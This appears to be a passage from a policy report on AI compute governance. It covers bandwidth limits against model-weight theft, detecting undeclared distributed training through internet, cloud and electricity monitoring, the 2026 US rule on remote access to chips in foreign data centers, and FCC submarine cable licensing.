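Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to stop thieves from copying its models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that these limits are part of the company's security at AI Safety Level 3, a tier in its safety policy. A thief has to send out all of a model's parameters, while normal use sends out only short answers.

A limit on outgoing traffic protects models from theft better when fewer chips share it. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, 72 chips send about 290 KB/s of text. At that rate, a thief would need 54 days to copy out the 1.34 TB of a model like DeepSeek-V3. A limit for a site of 100,000 chips would have to allow 400 MB/s, and the same theft would take under an hour. Tight limits therefore belong around small groups of chips, or around machines that store models and serve no customers.

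Anthropic sets these limits on its own machines to protect its property, so it can do without hashes, splitters and outside checks. A treaty verifier would need them because the operator might want the limits to fail.

### Conditions for using the device

The operator has to declare the site and let the verifier install equipment there. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centers from their design, and finding those is a separate problem. If a government refused access, the verifier would have no hashes to check. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation, just as nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state does not cooperate.

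Guards and sensors also have to make sure that no data leaves by another route. Cankaya's system overview calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters and any unusual radio or sound signals, with random inspections of the optical parts. An insider could also try to signal through power lines or heat. However, an operator who wants to cheat undetected has to defeat every safeguard on every attempt, because the verifier needs to catch only one attempt.

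Storage is affordable but raises legal questions, because the operator would have to keep customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required. Data retention laws differ between countries, and a customer's right to have messages deleted could conflict with the operator's duty to reproduce them.

The design also needs a physical test. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the packet-rewriting step in software, and the simulation ran at about 39 Mbps. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 Gbps, but other engineers have built hardware that rewrites packets at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one server for inference, one device and one server for checking. Security specialists would then have to try to get data past it.

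## Monitoring or slowing the public internet to find undeclared training

Taps and traffic records work only at sites that an operator has declared. But if a developer split a run among small undeclared sites, those sites would still have to exchange updates over the internet. Governments could ask internet providers to look for these exchanges, or try to prevent them by slowing everyone's connection.

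In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assessed monitoring and slowing the public internet for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the treaty draft. The study's simulations suggest that training split over many small, unregistered sites could exceed every proposed compute threshold, at a higher cost than training in one place. Rahman advises against both measures and recommends four others.

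### What an internet provider can observe

An internet provider can record the address at each end of a connection, the amount of data, and the size, direction and timing of the packets. It can rarely read the content, because most internet traffic is encrypted. The addresses may reveal little, since thousands of customers can share one hosting company. Each provider has records only of its own customers, so a government would have to combine several providers' records to see a whole training run.

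Volume is probably the most useful of these signals. Each contributor to Covenant-72B, the open run described earlier, sent about 13 Mbps and received about 240 Mbps on average. In a day that comes to

13 Mbps × 86,400 s ÷ 8 ≈ 140 GB sent

240 Mbps × 86,400 s ÷ 8 ≈ 2.6 TB received

A household with that much traffic would stand out, but a company that distributes video might not. Rahman calculates that a training run could work with much less traffic, within the capacity of an average American home connection.

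Encrypted traffic can still reveal information about its contents. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used packet sizes and timing to infer what people were asking 28 chatbot models. For many of the models, the method identified conversations on a target topic, such as money laundering, with no false alarms, even when other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. But it found only 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations. The test also covered inference, not training, and the users were not trying to hide anything.

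*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI agents on company computers, lists the drawbacks of analysing encrypted traffic. The observer needs a recording point on the route and a separately trained detector for each agent and provider. The detector gives only a probability and does not identify the user. Inferring the topic of a conversation also comes close to reading it, so a monitoring programme for AI training could become a tool for much wider surveillance.

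### False alarms among 100 million connections

Hidden training sites would be extremely rare, so even an accurate detector would be unreliable. If the false-alarm rate is higher than the share of real cases, most alarms are false even when the detector catches every real case (*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, 2018). *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in systems that look for hackers in network traffic, and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits their performance.

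An example with invented numbers shows the scale. Suppose a country has 100 million internet connections, of which 300 serve hidden training sites. A detector catches all 300 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 false alarms

300 ÷ 100,300 ≈ 0.3 percent of alarms are real

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 3 connections in a million, a false-alarm rate more than 300 times lower.

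Checking 100,000 alerts would take one analyst about four years of full-time work. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst, which comes to about 8,300 hours. Analysts looking for hidden training would also be unable to read the traffic, so someone would have to visit the site to settle most cases.

Inspectors may not need to visit every flagged address, though. One hidden site could contain evidence that leads to the others. If inspectors visited flagged addresses at random, the chance of finding at least one real site in 1,000 visits would be

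1 − (1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 95 percent

Without the detector, inspectors would need about a million visits. False alarms alone do not make monitoring useless, but inspectors would have to search about a thousand suspected premises, 99.7 percent of them innocent. If developers disguised their traffic well enough to cut the detection rate to 10 percent, inspectors would need about 10,000 visits.

### No test on real internet traffic

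By early December 2026 nobody had published a test of whether a detector can pick AI training out of real internet traffic. The nearest published work is a small laboratory experiment, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025). Shuvo and Hossain simulated several computers training a shared model, all on one PC with a gaming GPU, and recorded the packets. Some recordings also included web browsing as background noise. They then tested whether three standard classifiers could distinguish a type of model used mainly for images from one used for sequences. The best classifier was right on all 23 test recordings, and the other two each made one mistake.

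The perfect score came from only 23 recordings, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 percent. The experiment also compared two kinds of training with each other, not with ordinary traffic, so it did not measure how often a provider would mistake ordinary traffic for training. To show a false-alarm rate below 3 in a million, researchers would need about a million recordings of ordinary connections with no false alarms. Shuvo and Hossain think their small sample probably made the classifiers fit too closely to particular patterns.

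Other recent research detects training from signals inside or beside a data center. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the rhythm of training steps in simulated readings from a site's electricity meter. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87 percent against the most effective of eight ways of hiding. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses data from the chips. Both methods need a site that inspectors already know about. If a method with a 1 percent false-alarm rate were applied to 100 million connections, it would produce a million false alarms.

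### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private developers and against governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on public bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
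| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

A cap on internet bandwidth could in principle make undeclared training much more expensive. In Rahman's simulation of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 30 Mbps makes the hardware about four times as expensive, and cutting it to 10 Mbps makes it about 90 times as expensive. But the average American home connection downloads at 310 Mbps, so a 10 Mbps cap would make it about 30 times slower. The government would have to impose the cap on nearly everyone, because it could not audit every broadband customer, and a developer with hundreds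 of thousands of dollars of chips at each site would pay for a faster line. Exempting businesses would not work, because a hidden site could be a business too. The caps discussed earlier for links between servers avoid this problem, since they apply only to AI chips in data centers.

The "high" rating for caps seems to be based on the assumption that a government could enforce them. Elsewhere the study describes both caps and traffic monitoring as likely ineffective against a determined and skilled developer.

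Monitoring scores even worse because the traffic is encrypted and modest in volume, and Rahman thinks developers could disguise its pattern without slowing their training. He calls for more research but expects evaders to have the advantage. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is slightly more favourable to monitoring. It suggests governments could enlist internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might defeat this.

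In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, most include short-notice inspections and five protect whistleblowers, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence. They do not estimate how small a site signals intelligence could find. They expect that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

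### The four recommended measures

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. It suits this problem because split training is less efficient and therefore needs more chips in total. Rahman would combine the registry with location checks, which use the internet in a different way. A server at a known place sends a chip a cryptographic challenge, and only that chip can answer it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

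(10 ms ÷ 2) × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km

away, and answers to several servers narrow the area. If many chips stopped answering, that would itself be a warning. A developer can slow a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so this use of a network is harder to cheat than traffic analysis. However, today's chips do not have the feature, and manufacturers cannot add it to many of those already sold. The gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

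Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. A project spread over more sites needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. Such a programme would do much less against a foreign government's secret project, because the project's staff would be hard to reach.

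The number of potential informants may also be smaller than Rahman suggests. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a site with 16 H100s needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians could maintain 130 such sites. Electricians and building staff might still notice an unusual installation.

The treaty draft now includes a memory threshold of 1,280 GB for unregistered clusters. Without it, a developer could choose chips with unusually large memories and train a bigger model at each site. Rahman estimates that the threshold would shrink the largest model an unregistered site could hold by about 60 percent, require about five times as many sites for the same quality, and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half. Developers could still split training across sites, but each extra site would give inspectors and informants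 another chance to discover the run.

Short-notice inspections have a precedent in New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Finding one site could reveal the rest of the network. With some training methods, a run can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

### How far the simulation extrapolates

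Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The largest scenarios extrapolate these estimates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but reports substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. Some assumptions also favour the developer, such as ample good training text and up to two years to finish training.

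A split run that passes a FLOP threshold may also produce a worse model than a conventional run of the same size. By Rahman's own adjustment for quality, a split run credited with 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This difference matters more to a government worried about what the model can do than to one enforcing a law based on FLOP.

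### Cloud records and electricity meters

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful, but they would rely on cloud companies, not internet providers. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many, for how long, and how much data each customer sends and receives. If the companies shared these records with one another or a regulator, they could look for several medium-sized jobs that together make up one large run. Checking only these customers would also produce fewer false alarms. If 100,000 customers rented AI chips, again an invented number, a detector with the same 0.1 percent error rate would produce 100 false alarms instead of 100,000.

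Their conclusion comes from analysis, not from a trial on real customer records. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that they check customers' identities, and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. Kryś and colleagues also think data volumes and addresses might reveal split runs, but they expect detection to be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Neither approach would find a developer who owns the chips.

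Electricity use offers a way to look for undeclared training. According to Parshall, 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers at roughly 4,000 sites were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

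Sites on the premises of large electricity users are much harder to spot, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 130 small sites, which could be among some 235,000 premises in the United States. Assuming inspectors never overlook a site, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with fewer than 3,000 visits a year, or about 6,700 if the sites could also be at the very largest premises. By comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

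Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer sites. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Parshall's estimate rises to between 24,000 and 40,000 inspections a year. The treaty draft also prohibits runs a tenth that size. If such a run used two sites, the same calculation gives about 90,000 inspections a year.

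## Chinese developers' use of chips in foreign data centers

Inspections and electricity records help a government find chips only on its own territory. Chinese developers that cannot buy restricted American chips can rent them in countries such as Malaysia. American export law largely allowed this until November 2026, but the United States now requires licences for large rentals of this kind. The new rule applies to the companies that supply and operate the chips and does not restrict the international network connection.

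### What has to cross the border

A developer who trains abroad rents servers and uses them much as it would its own:

1. The developer copies its training data and code to storage at the foreign site.
2. Its engineers log in from home, start the run and watch measurements such as the model's error.
3. The chips exchange gradients and partial results over the site's own network.
4. The developer copies the finished model home, or leaves it abroad and serves customers from there.

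Only the third step needs very fast links, and none of its traffic leaves the building. The largest transfer across the border is usually the training data. For 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3,

15 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 30 TB

30 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 Gbps = 24,000 s ≈ 6.7 hours

The finished model is much smaller. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, which a 10 Gbps line can transfer in about 9 minutes.

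The gradients are far larger in total. V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens, so its pretraining took at least 235,000 steps. At 1.34 TB per step, one copy of the model would send

235,000 × 1.34 TB ≈ 315 PB

or about 10,000 times as much as the training data. Over the same 10 Gbps line, that would take eight years.

Training can start before all the data has arrived, so the developer needs less than 10 Gbps. Sending 30 TB over a two-month run requires about 46 Mbps, less than the median upload speed of a fixed line in the United States. Distance also hardly matters, since it delays the engineers' commands by only a fraction of a second.

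Images and video take up much more space than text. Sending a petabyte over a 10 Gbps line takes about nine days, and many developers would rather not send that much data across a monitored border. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with training data on hard drives.

### The gap in export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers could therefore give customers remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to them.

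Since 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May. A Chinese company could not freely buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese one. The guidance also let genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

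American officials and lawmakers had tried three other approaches to cloud access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It would have given the government information about training runs without prohibiting them. The proposal covered American companies and the foreign resellers of their services, so a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia servers would not have had to report anything.

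A year later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The control on weights came closest to regulating what a developer sends across a border. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

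The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips the way it controls their shipment.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) achieves a similar result without a new law by attaching a condition to the chips. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

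Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country now needs a licence if two conditions hold:

- the chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China;
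- the exporter has "knowledge" of this.

The Bureau will judge applications case by case. The duty to apply continues after the sale, so if a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts to provide that much computing power to Chinese ones, its owner or operator must apply. Operators who already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

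A separate part of the rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass chips on to other countries. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

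The rule's licence requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it does not seem to cover an American company that buys chips at home and rents them to a Chinese customer from a data center in the United States. The 2024 proposal's reporting requirements, at least, would have covered that company.

### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the arithmetic measure that the Bureau introduced for single chips in 2023. To apply it to a data center, the operator adds up the chips. An H100 counts for 15,824, so

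12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same score per chip, would exceed the threshold 2.7 times over.

At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, twice the limit on training runs in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. They could match DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about five and a half months, but matching Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would take 70 years. The threshold therefore hinders runs near the frontier much more than runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

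The rule counts computing power regardless of how it is used, so a Chinese company that only wanted to run a finished model for its customers would need the same chips and reach the same threshold as one training a model. An interconnect limit would be meant to permit running models, but the Bureau regards both training and running advanced models as potential threats and leaves any distinction to its licensing officers.

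### What operators have to know about customers

Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so an operator cannot escape the rule by never asking who owns a customer.

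The rule covers indirect access too. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sublets them to a Chinese developer, the operator in Malaysia is still providing access to that developer. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers American chips built into a foreign-made product, however small their share of it.

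These checks concern ownership, which operators can look up in company registers but cannot always establish. A developer could rent chips through a company whose listed owners have no connection to China. Operators would then have to notice other signs, such as who pays the bills or where the engineers log in from. The IP addresses of those logins are among the few kinds of network data that could help enforce the rule.

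### Where the rule mentions networks

The Bureau considers network connections only when deciding which chips to count together under the rule. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites joined by digital or other links that pool their capacity, share work and copy data to one another, so that they function as one. The definition has no minimum bandwidth, unlike Executive Order 14110 (100 Gbps) and the treaty draft (25 Gbps). It also lacks the order's requirement that all the machines be in one data center, so a cloud company cannot stay below the threshold merely by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several connected sites.

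Unconnected companies are harder to cover. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, so that each operator stays below the threshold. The developer could link the sites itself, using low-communication training. By Epoch AI's scaling rule, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much computing as one, so the 3,500 chips could match DeepSeek-V3 in about 50 days. With updates compressed to 4 bits, each site would send less than 20 Gbps. Nobody has shown that such training works for a model this large. It is also uncertain whether the developer's own software would make the sites "linked", since the definition seems to describe sites that an operator runs as one system.

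The licence requirement for the five countries limits this option, because a Malaysian operator now needs permission for new chips, whoever its customers are. The option remains open for chips already installed there and for sites in countries such as Japan, where only the threshold applies.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether the Bureau might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A test based on links gives operators a reason to keep some sites unconnected. Nvidia responded similarly to the 2022 chip rule by slowing its chips' connections to stay below the limit.

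### Early effects and objections

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, and the deadline for existing services was more than two months away, so the evidence of its effects consists of forecasts. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Complete loss is the worst case, since the Bureau can grant licences and smaller rentals need none, but the forecast suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on foreign chips.

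Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible delay for Chinese models at up to nine months. This delay should not all be attributed to the rule, because American developers are also trying to stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

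According to Introl, Chinese developers can also apply to buy Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, for use in China, subject to a 25 percent tariff, a cap on volume and third-party testing. They can instead use chips from Chinese manufacturers, and a foreign data center that used only those might fall outside the rule.

Some objections concern how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written itself. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*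 (2026) points out that issuing an interim final rule let the Commerce Department skip much of the normal procedure, which would have allowed comments before the rule took effect.

The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the rule contestable where it addresses whether Chinese companies' past remote access to earlier data centers was lawful. Operators had relied on the Bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and some may now face enforcement over services they thought were legal. The firm also names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues on which companies should consider commenting to the Bureau.

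### Why the rule targets operators instead of cables

The Bureau presents the rule as a logical extension of its controls on chip shipments, which give it authority that it lacks over foreign networks. American export law still applies to an American chip in Malaysia, and applies again when the chip's use changes. But a cable between Malaysia and China need not land in the United States, and American cable licences cover only systems that land there.

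A government with authority over the cable would still struggle to use it to govern training. To make the 30 TB transfer take a year, it would have to limit the developer's connection to under 8 Mbps, which is too slow for many offices. The transfer would also be encrypted and would look like a company's routine backup. If the government blocked the transfer, the developer could carry the data on a few hard drives.

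The operator, by contrast, knows how many chips a customer rents and who pays for them, and can switch them off. It also needs a continuing supply of American chips, so the Bureau can threaten its future business. Under the rule, possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion include import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This pressure works best on large operators that want the next generation of Nvidia hardware. It would have less effect on a small company that already has the chips it needs and is willing to hide a Chinese customer for a higher price.

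## Submarine cables and the 2026 US rules on them

Anyone who lands or operates a submarine cable in the United States needs a licence, but the US has no say over a cable between Malaysia and China. On 25 June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, voted to license the companies that run the equipment at the ends of cables that land in the United States. It also moved to bar equipment from China and other countries that it deems foreign adversaries. It cited spying and sabotage as its reasons. No government has publicly used submarine cables to limit AI training. In announcing the vote, the FCC (2026) said the rules would support the capacity that AI increasingly needs.

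### How a cable works and who controls it

A submarine cable contains glass fibres in pairs, one fibre for each direction. Light weakens as it travels, so every 60 to 100 km the cable passes through a repeater, a sealed device that amplifies the signal. A copper conductor inside the cable carries electricity from the shore to the repeaters. The cable comes ashore at a landing station. Submarine line terminal equipment turns the light into electrical signals for networks on land, and does the reverse for outgoing traffic. This equipment can be in the landing station or in a data center far inland, according to the FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the public draft of the June order.

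The power supply limits how many fibres a long cable can hold. MAREA, the cable between the United States and Spain, has eight pairs that carry about 25 Tbps each. Anjana, Meta's newer cable on a similar route, has 24 pairs and a design capacity of 480 Tbps. A standard land cable with 288 strands, at 51.2 Tbps per pair, could carry

144 pairs × 51.2 Tbps ≈ 7,400 Tbps

or about 15 times as much as Anjana.

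FDD's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2026), a comment to the FCC from a Washington think tank, puts the cables' share of global internet traffic at nearly 95 percent, slightly below the usual estimate of 99. In 2016, internet carriers still accounted for most of the demand for international capacity. By 2020, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft used two thirds of that capacity, and the share of such companies has grown since. These companies are also becoming sole owners of cables. Amazon announced Fastnet, the first cable it will build alone, in November 2025, and Meta plans a cable called Project Waterworth that would reach five continents.

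A cable's owner does not always control the traffic on it. The owner can sell capacity on wavelengths that it lights itself. It can also sell dark fibre, usually for 10 to 20 years, in which case the buyer installs its own terminal equipment and runs its own network. Buyers can resell part of a fibre, and several companies can share one pair by using different parts of the light spectrum.

Until the 2026 order, a buyer of dark fibre generally needed no licence. The rules covered companies that controlled an American landing station, or that owned at least 5 percent of a cable and used its American landing points. Team Telecom, a group from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments that reviews licence applications, warned that an unlicensed company could have "connectivity comparable to operating their own communications cable".

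### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The FCC had already rewritten its cable rules in August 2025, for the first time in 25 years, to protect American networks from foreign adversaries. Under its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures*, the FCC would normally refuse applications from companies that a foreign adversary owned or controlled. Licence holders could no longer sign new leases that let such companies install their own terminal equipment. Applicants had to promise not to use anything on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services that threaten national security. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, justified the plan by citing threats to cables from countries such as China, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

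The 2026 order extends the licensing requirement to anyone who owns or operates terminal equipment on a cable that lands in the United States. Most companies receive the licence automatically, but companies that a foreign adversary controls do not. Operators must maintain security plans and report each year how much capacity they hold. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the final order, *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, confirms the licensing requirement.

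The equipment ban is much broader than the Covered List. In the draft, it covers fibre, repeaters, branching units, power feeds, terminal equipment and cable management software. It applies if a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction carried out any major stage of production, including design. New cables may not contain any such equipment, and although it may stay in existing cables, nobody may add more.

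In exchange, the FCC offers trusted builders a faster process. It used to refer every application to Team Telecom for review, but applicants that meet ten security standards can now normally skip that step. The standards forbid connecting to foreign adversaries' cables or leasing to companies those adversaries control, and they require outside audits.

The FCC's authority comes from the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, which requires a licence to "land or operate" a cable. Microsoft and several trade groups argued that a customer's terminal equipment affects only that customer's traffic, so the customer does not operate the cable. The FCC cited a 1921 dictionary, which defined "operate" as causing something to perform work, and concluded that a company that lights a fibre operates the cable. It also claimed the power to attach new conditions to licences it has already granted.

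Most of the order did not take effect at once. In July the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date for Certain Submarine Cable* (2026) set 25 September as the date for a few provisions, mainly definitions. The terminal equipment licence and the equipment ban cannot take effect until the White House budget office reviews their reporting requirements. The FCC had set no date for them by August, according to *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a review by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO. The FCC expects the order to cost companies a one-time $28.5 million and $10.7 million a year.

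The FCC does not yet have a full list of who runs terminal equipment, but it plans to collect one from licence holders. In August, the trade group INCOMPAS (2026) asked the FCC not to add further requirements until it has the list, and not to make cable owners police their customers.

### How AI entered the debate

The FCC cites AI as a reason to build submarine cables faster and protect them better. Its *Chairman Carr Proposes to Accelerate the Buildout of Secure Submarine Cable Infrastructure* (2026) presents the proposal as carrying out goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

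Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the terminal equipment licence in a letter of January 2026. It warned that a hostile operator could cut off AI services or slow traffic until they stopped working properly. The operator could also intercept data, because the encryption commonly used between data centers protects only the stretch between the two sets of terminal equipment. Whoever runs that equipment may see the traffic unless the sender has encrypted it separately. A coalition of companies replied that Anthropic's comments contained technical errors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026). The FCC relied on Anthropic's warnings in its draft.

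The letter describes a threat that is much the same as the control a government would need to restrict training. A company that runs terminal equipment can limit or stop the traffic passing through it. The FCC makes this point too, and says an owner could view, control or stop communications in an emergency.

China objected on commercial grounds. Its Ministry of Commerce condemned the measures, according to *FCC Tightens Grasp on Submarine Cable Oversight Amid Rising Security Concerns* (2026). Beijing demanded that Washington withdraw them and treat Chinese firms fairly, according to Specht's *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (2026). Three weeks before the vote, *Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the United States of treating ordinary purchases as security threats to shut out Chinese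 suppliers. It predicted that the policy would backfire because the industry's supply chains cross many borders.

### Cables that governments blocked or rerouted

American officials have stopped or changed several cables, always for security reasons. Google and Facebook planned the Pacific Light Cable Network with a Chinese-owned partner to connect Los Angeles and Hong Kong. In June 2020 Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection because it feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data. The companies gave up that connection and used the cable to reach Taiwan and the Philippines. Hong Kong remained connected to the United States by other routes.

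In November 2022, Team Telecom recommended against extending the ARCOS-1 cable to Cuba. A Cuban state company would have leased capacity on the new segment, and officials expected it to serve Cuban intelligence. The United States also pressed the telephone companies behind SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France, to choose the American builder SubCom over its Chinese competitor HMN Technologies. SubCom won the contract in 2022, and two Chinese carriers left the project.

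These decisions mainly changed where a cable landed, who built it or who could lease it, rather than how much data could cross an ocean.

### Damage to cables and its effect on cloud services

Accidents and suspected sabotage show what happens when a region suddenly loses capacity. In February 2024 three cables broke in the Red Sea, probably when the anchor of the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship hit by a Houthi missile, dragged across them. HGC, a Hong Kong carrier, estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Repairs took months, partly because repair ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters. In September 2025 more cables failed near Jeddah. Microsoft's Azure cloud service stayed available, but the company warned customers that traffic through the Middle East would be slower and sent it by other routes.

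Two cables in the Baltic failed within two days in November 2024, and crews repaired both in under two weeks. On Christmas Day that year, the tanker *Eagle S* damaged a power cable and four telecommunications cables between Finland and its neighbours. In February 2025, the *Hong Tai 58*, a ship with a Chinese crew, cut a cable near Taiwan that led to the Penghu islands, and a Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison. In both regions, operators moved traffic to other cables and cloud services continued with little disruption.

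If a submarine cable failed and the other routes lacked spare capacity, a training run that synchronizes its gradients across the ocean at every step would slow down or stop. A low-communication run would lose much less, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let a site drop out and rejoin later.

Governments are mainly trying to make repairs faster. *Subsea shift* (Blackman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published recommendations on delays in laying and repairing cables.

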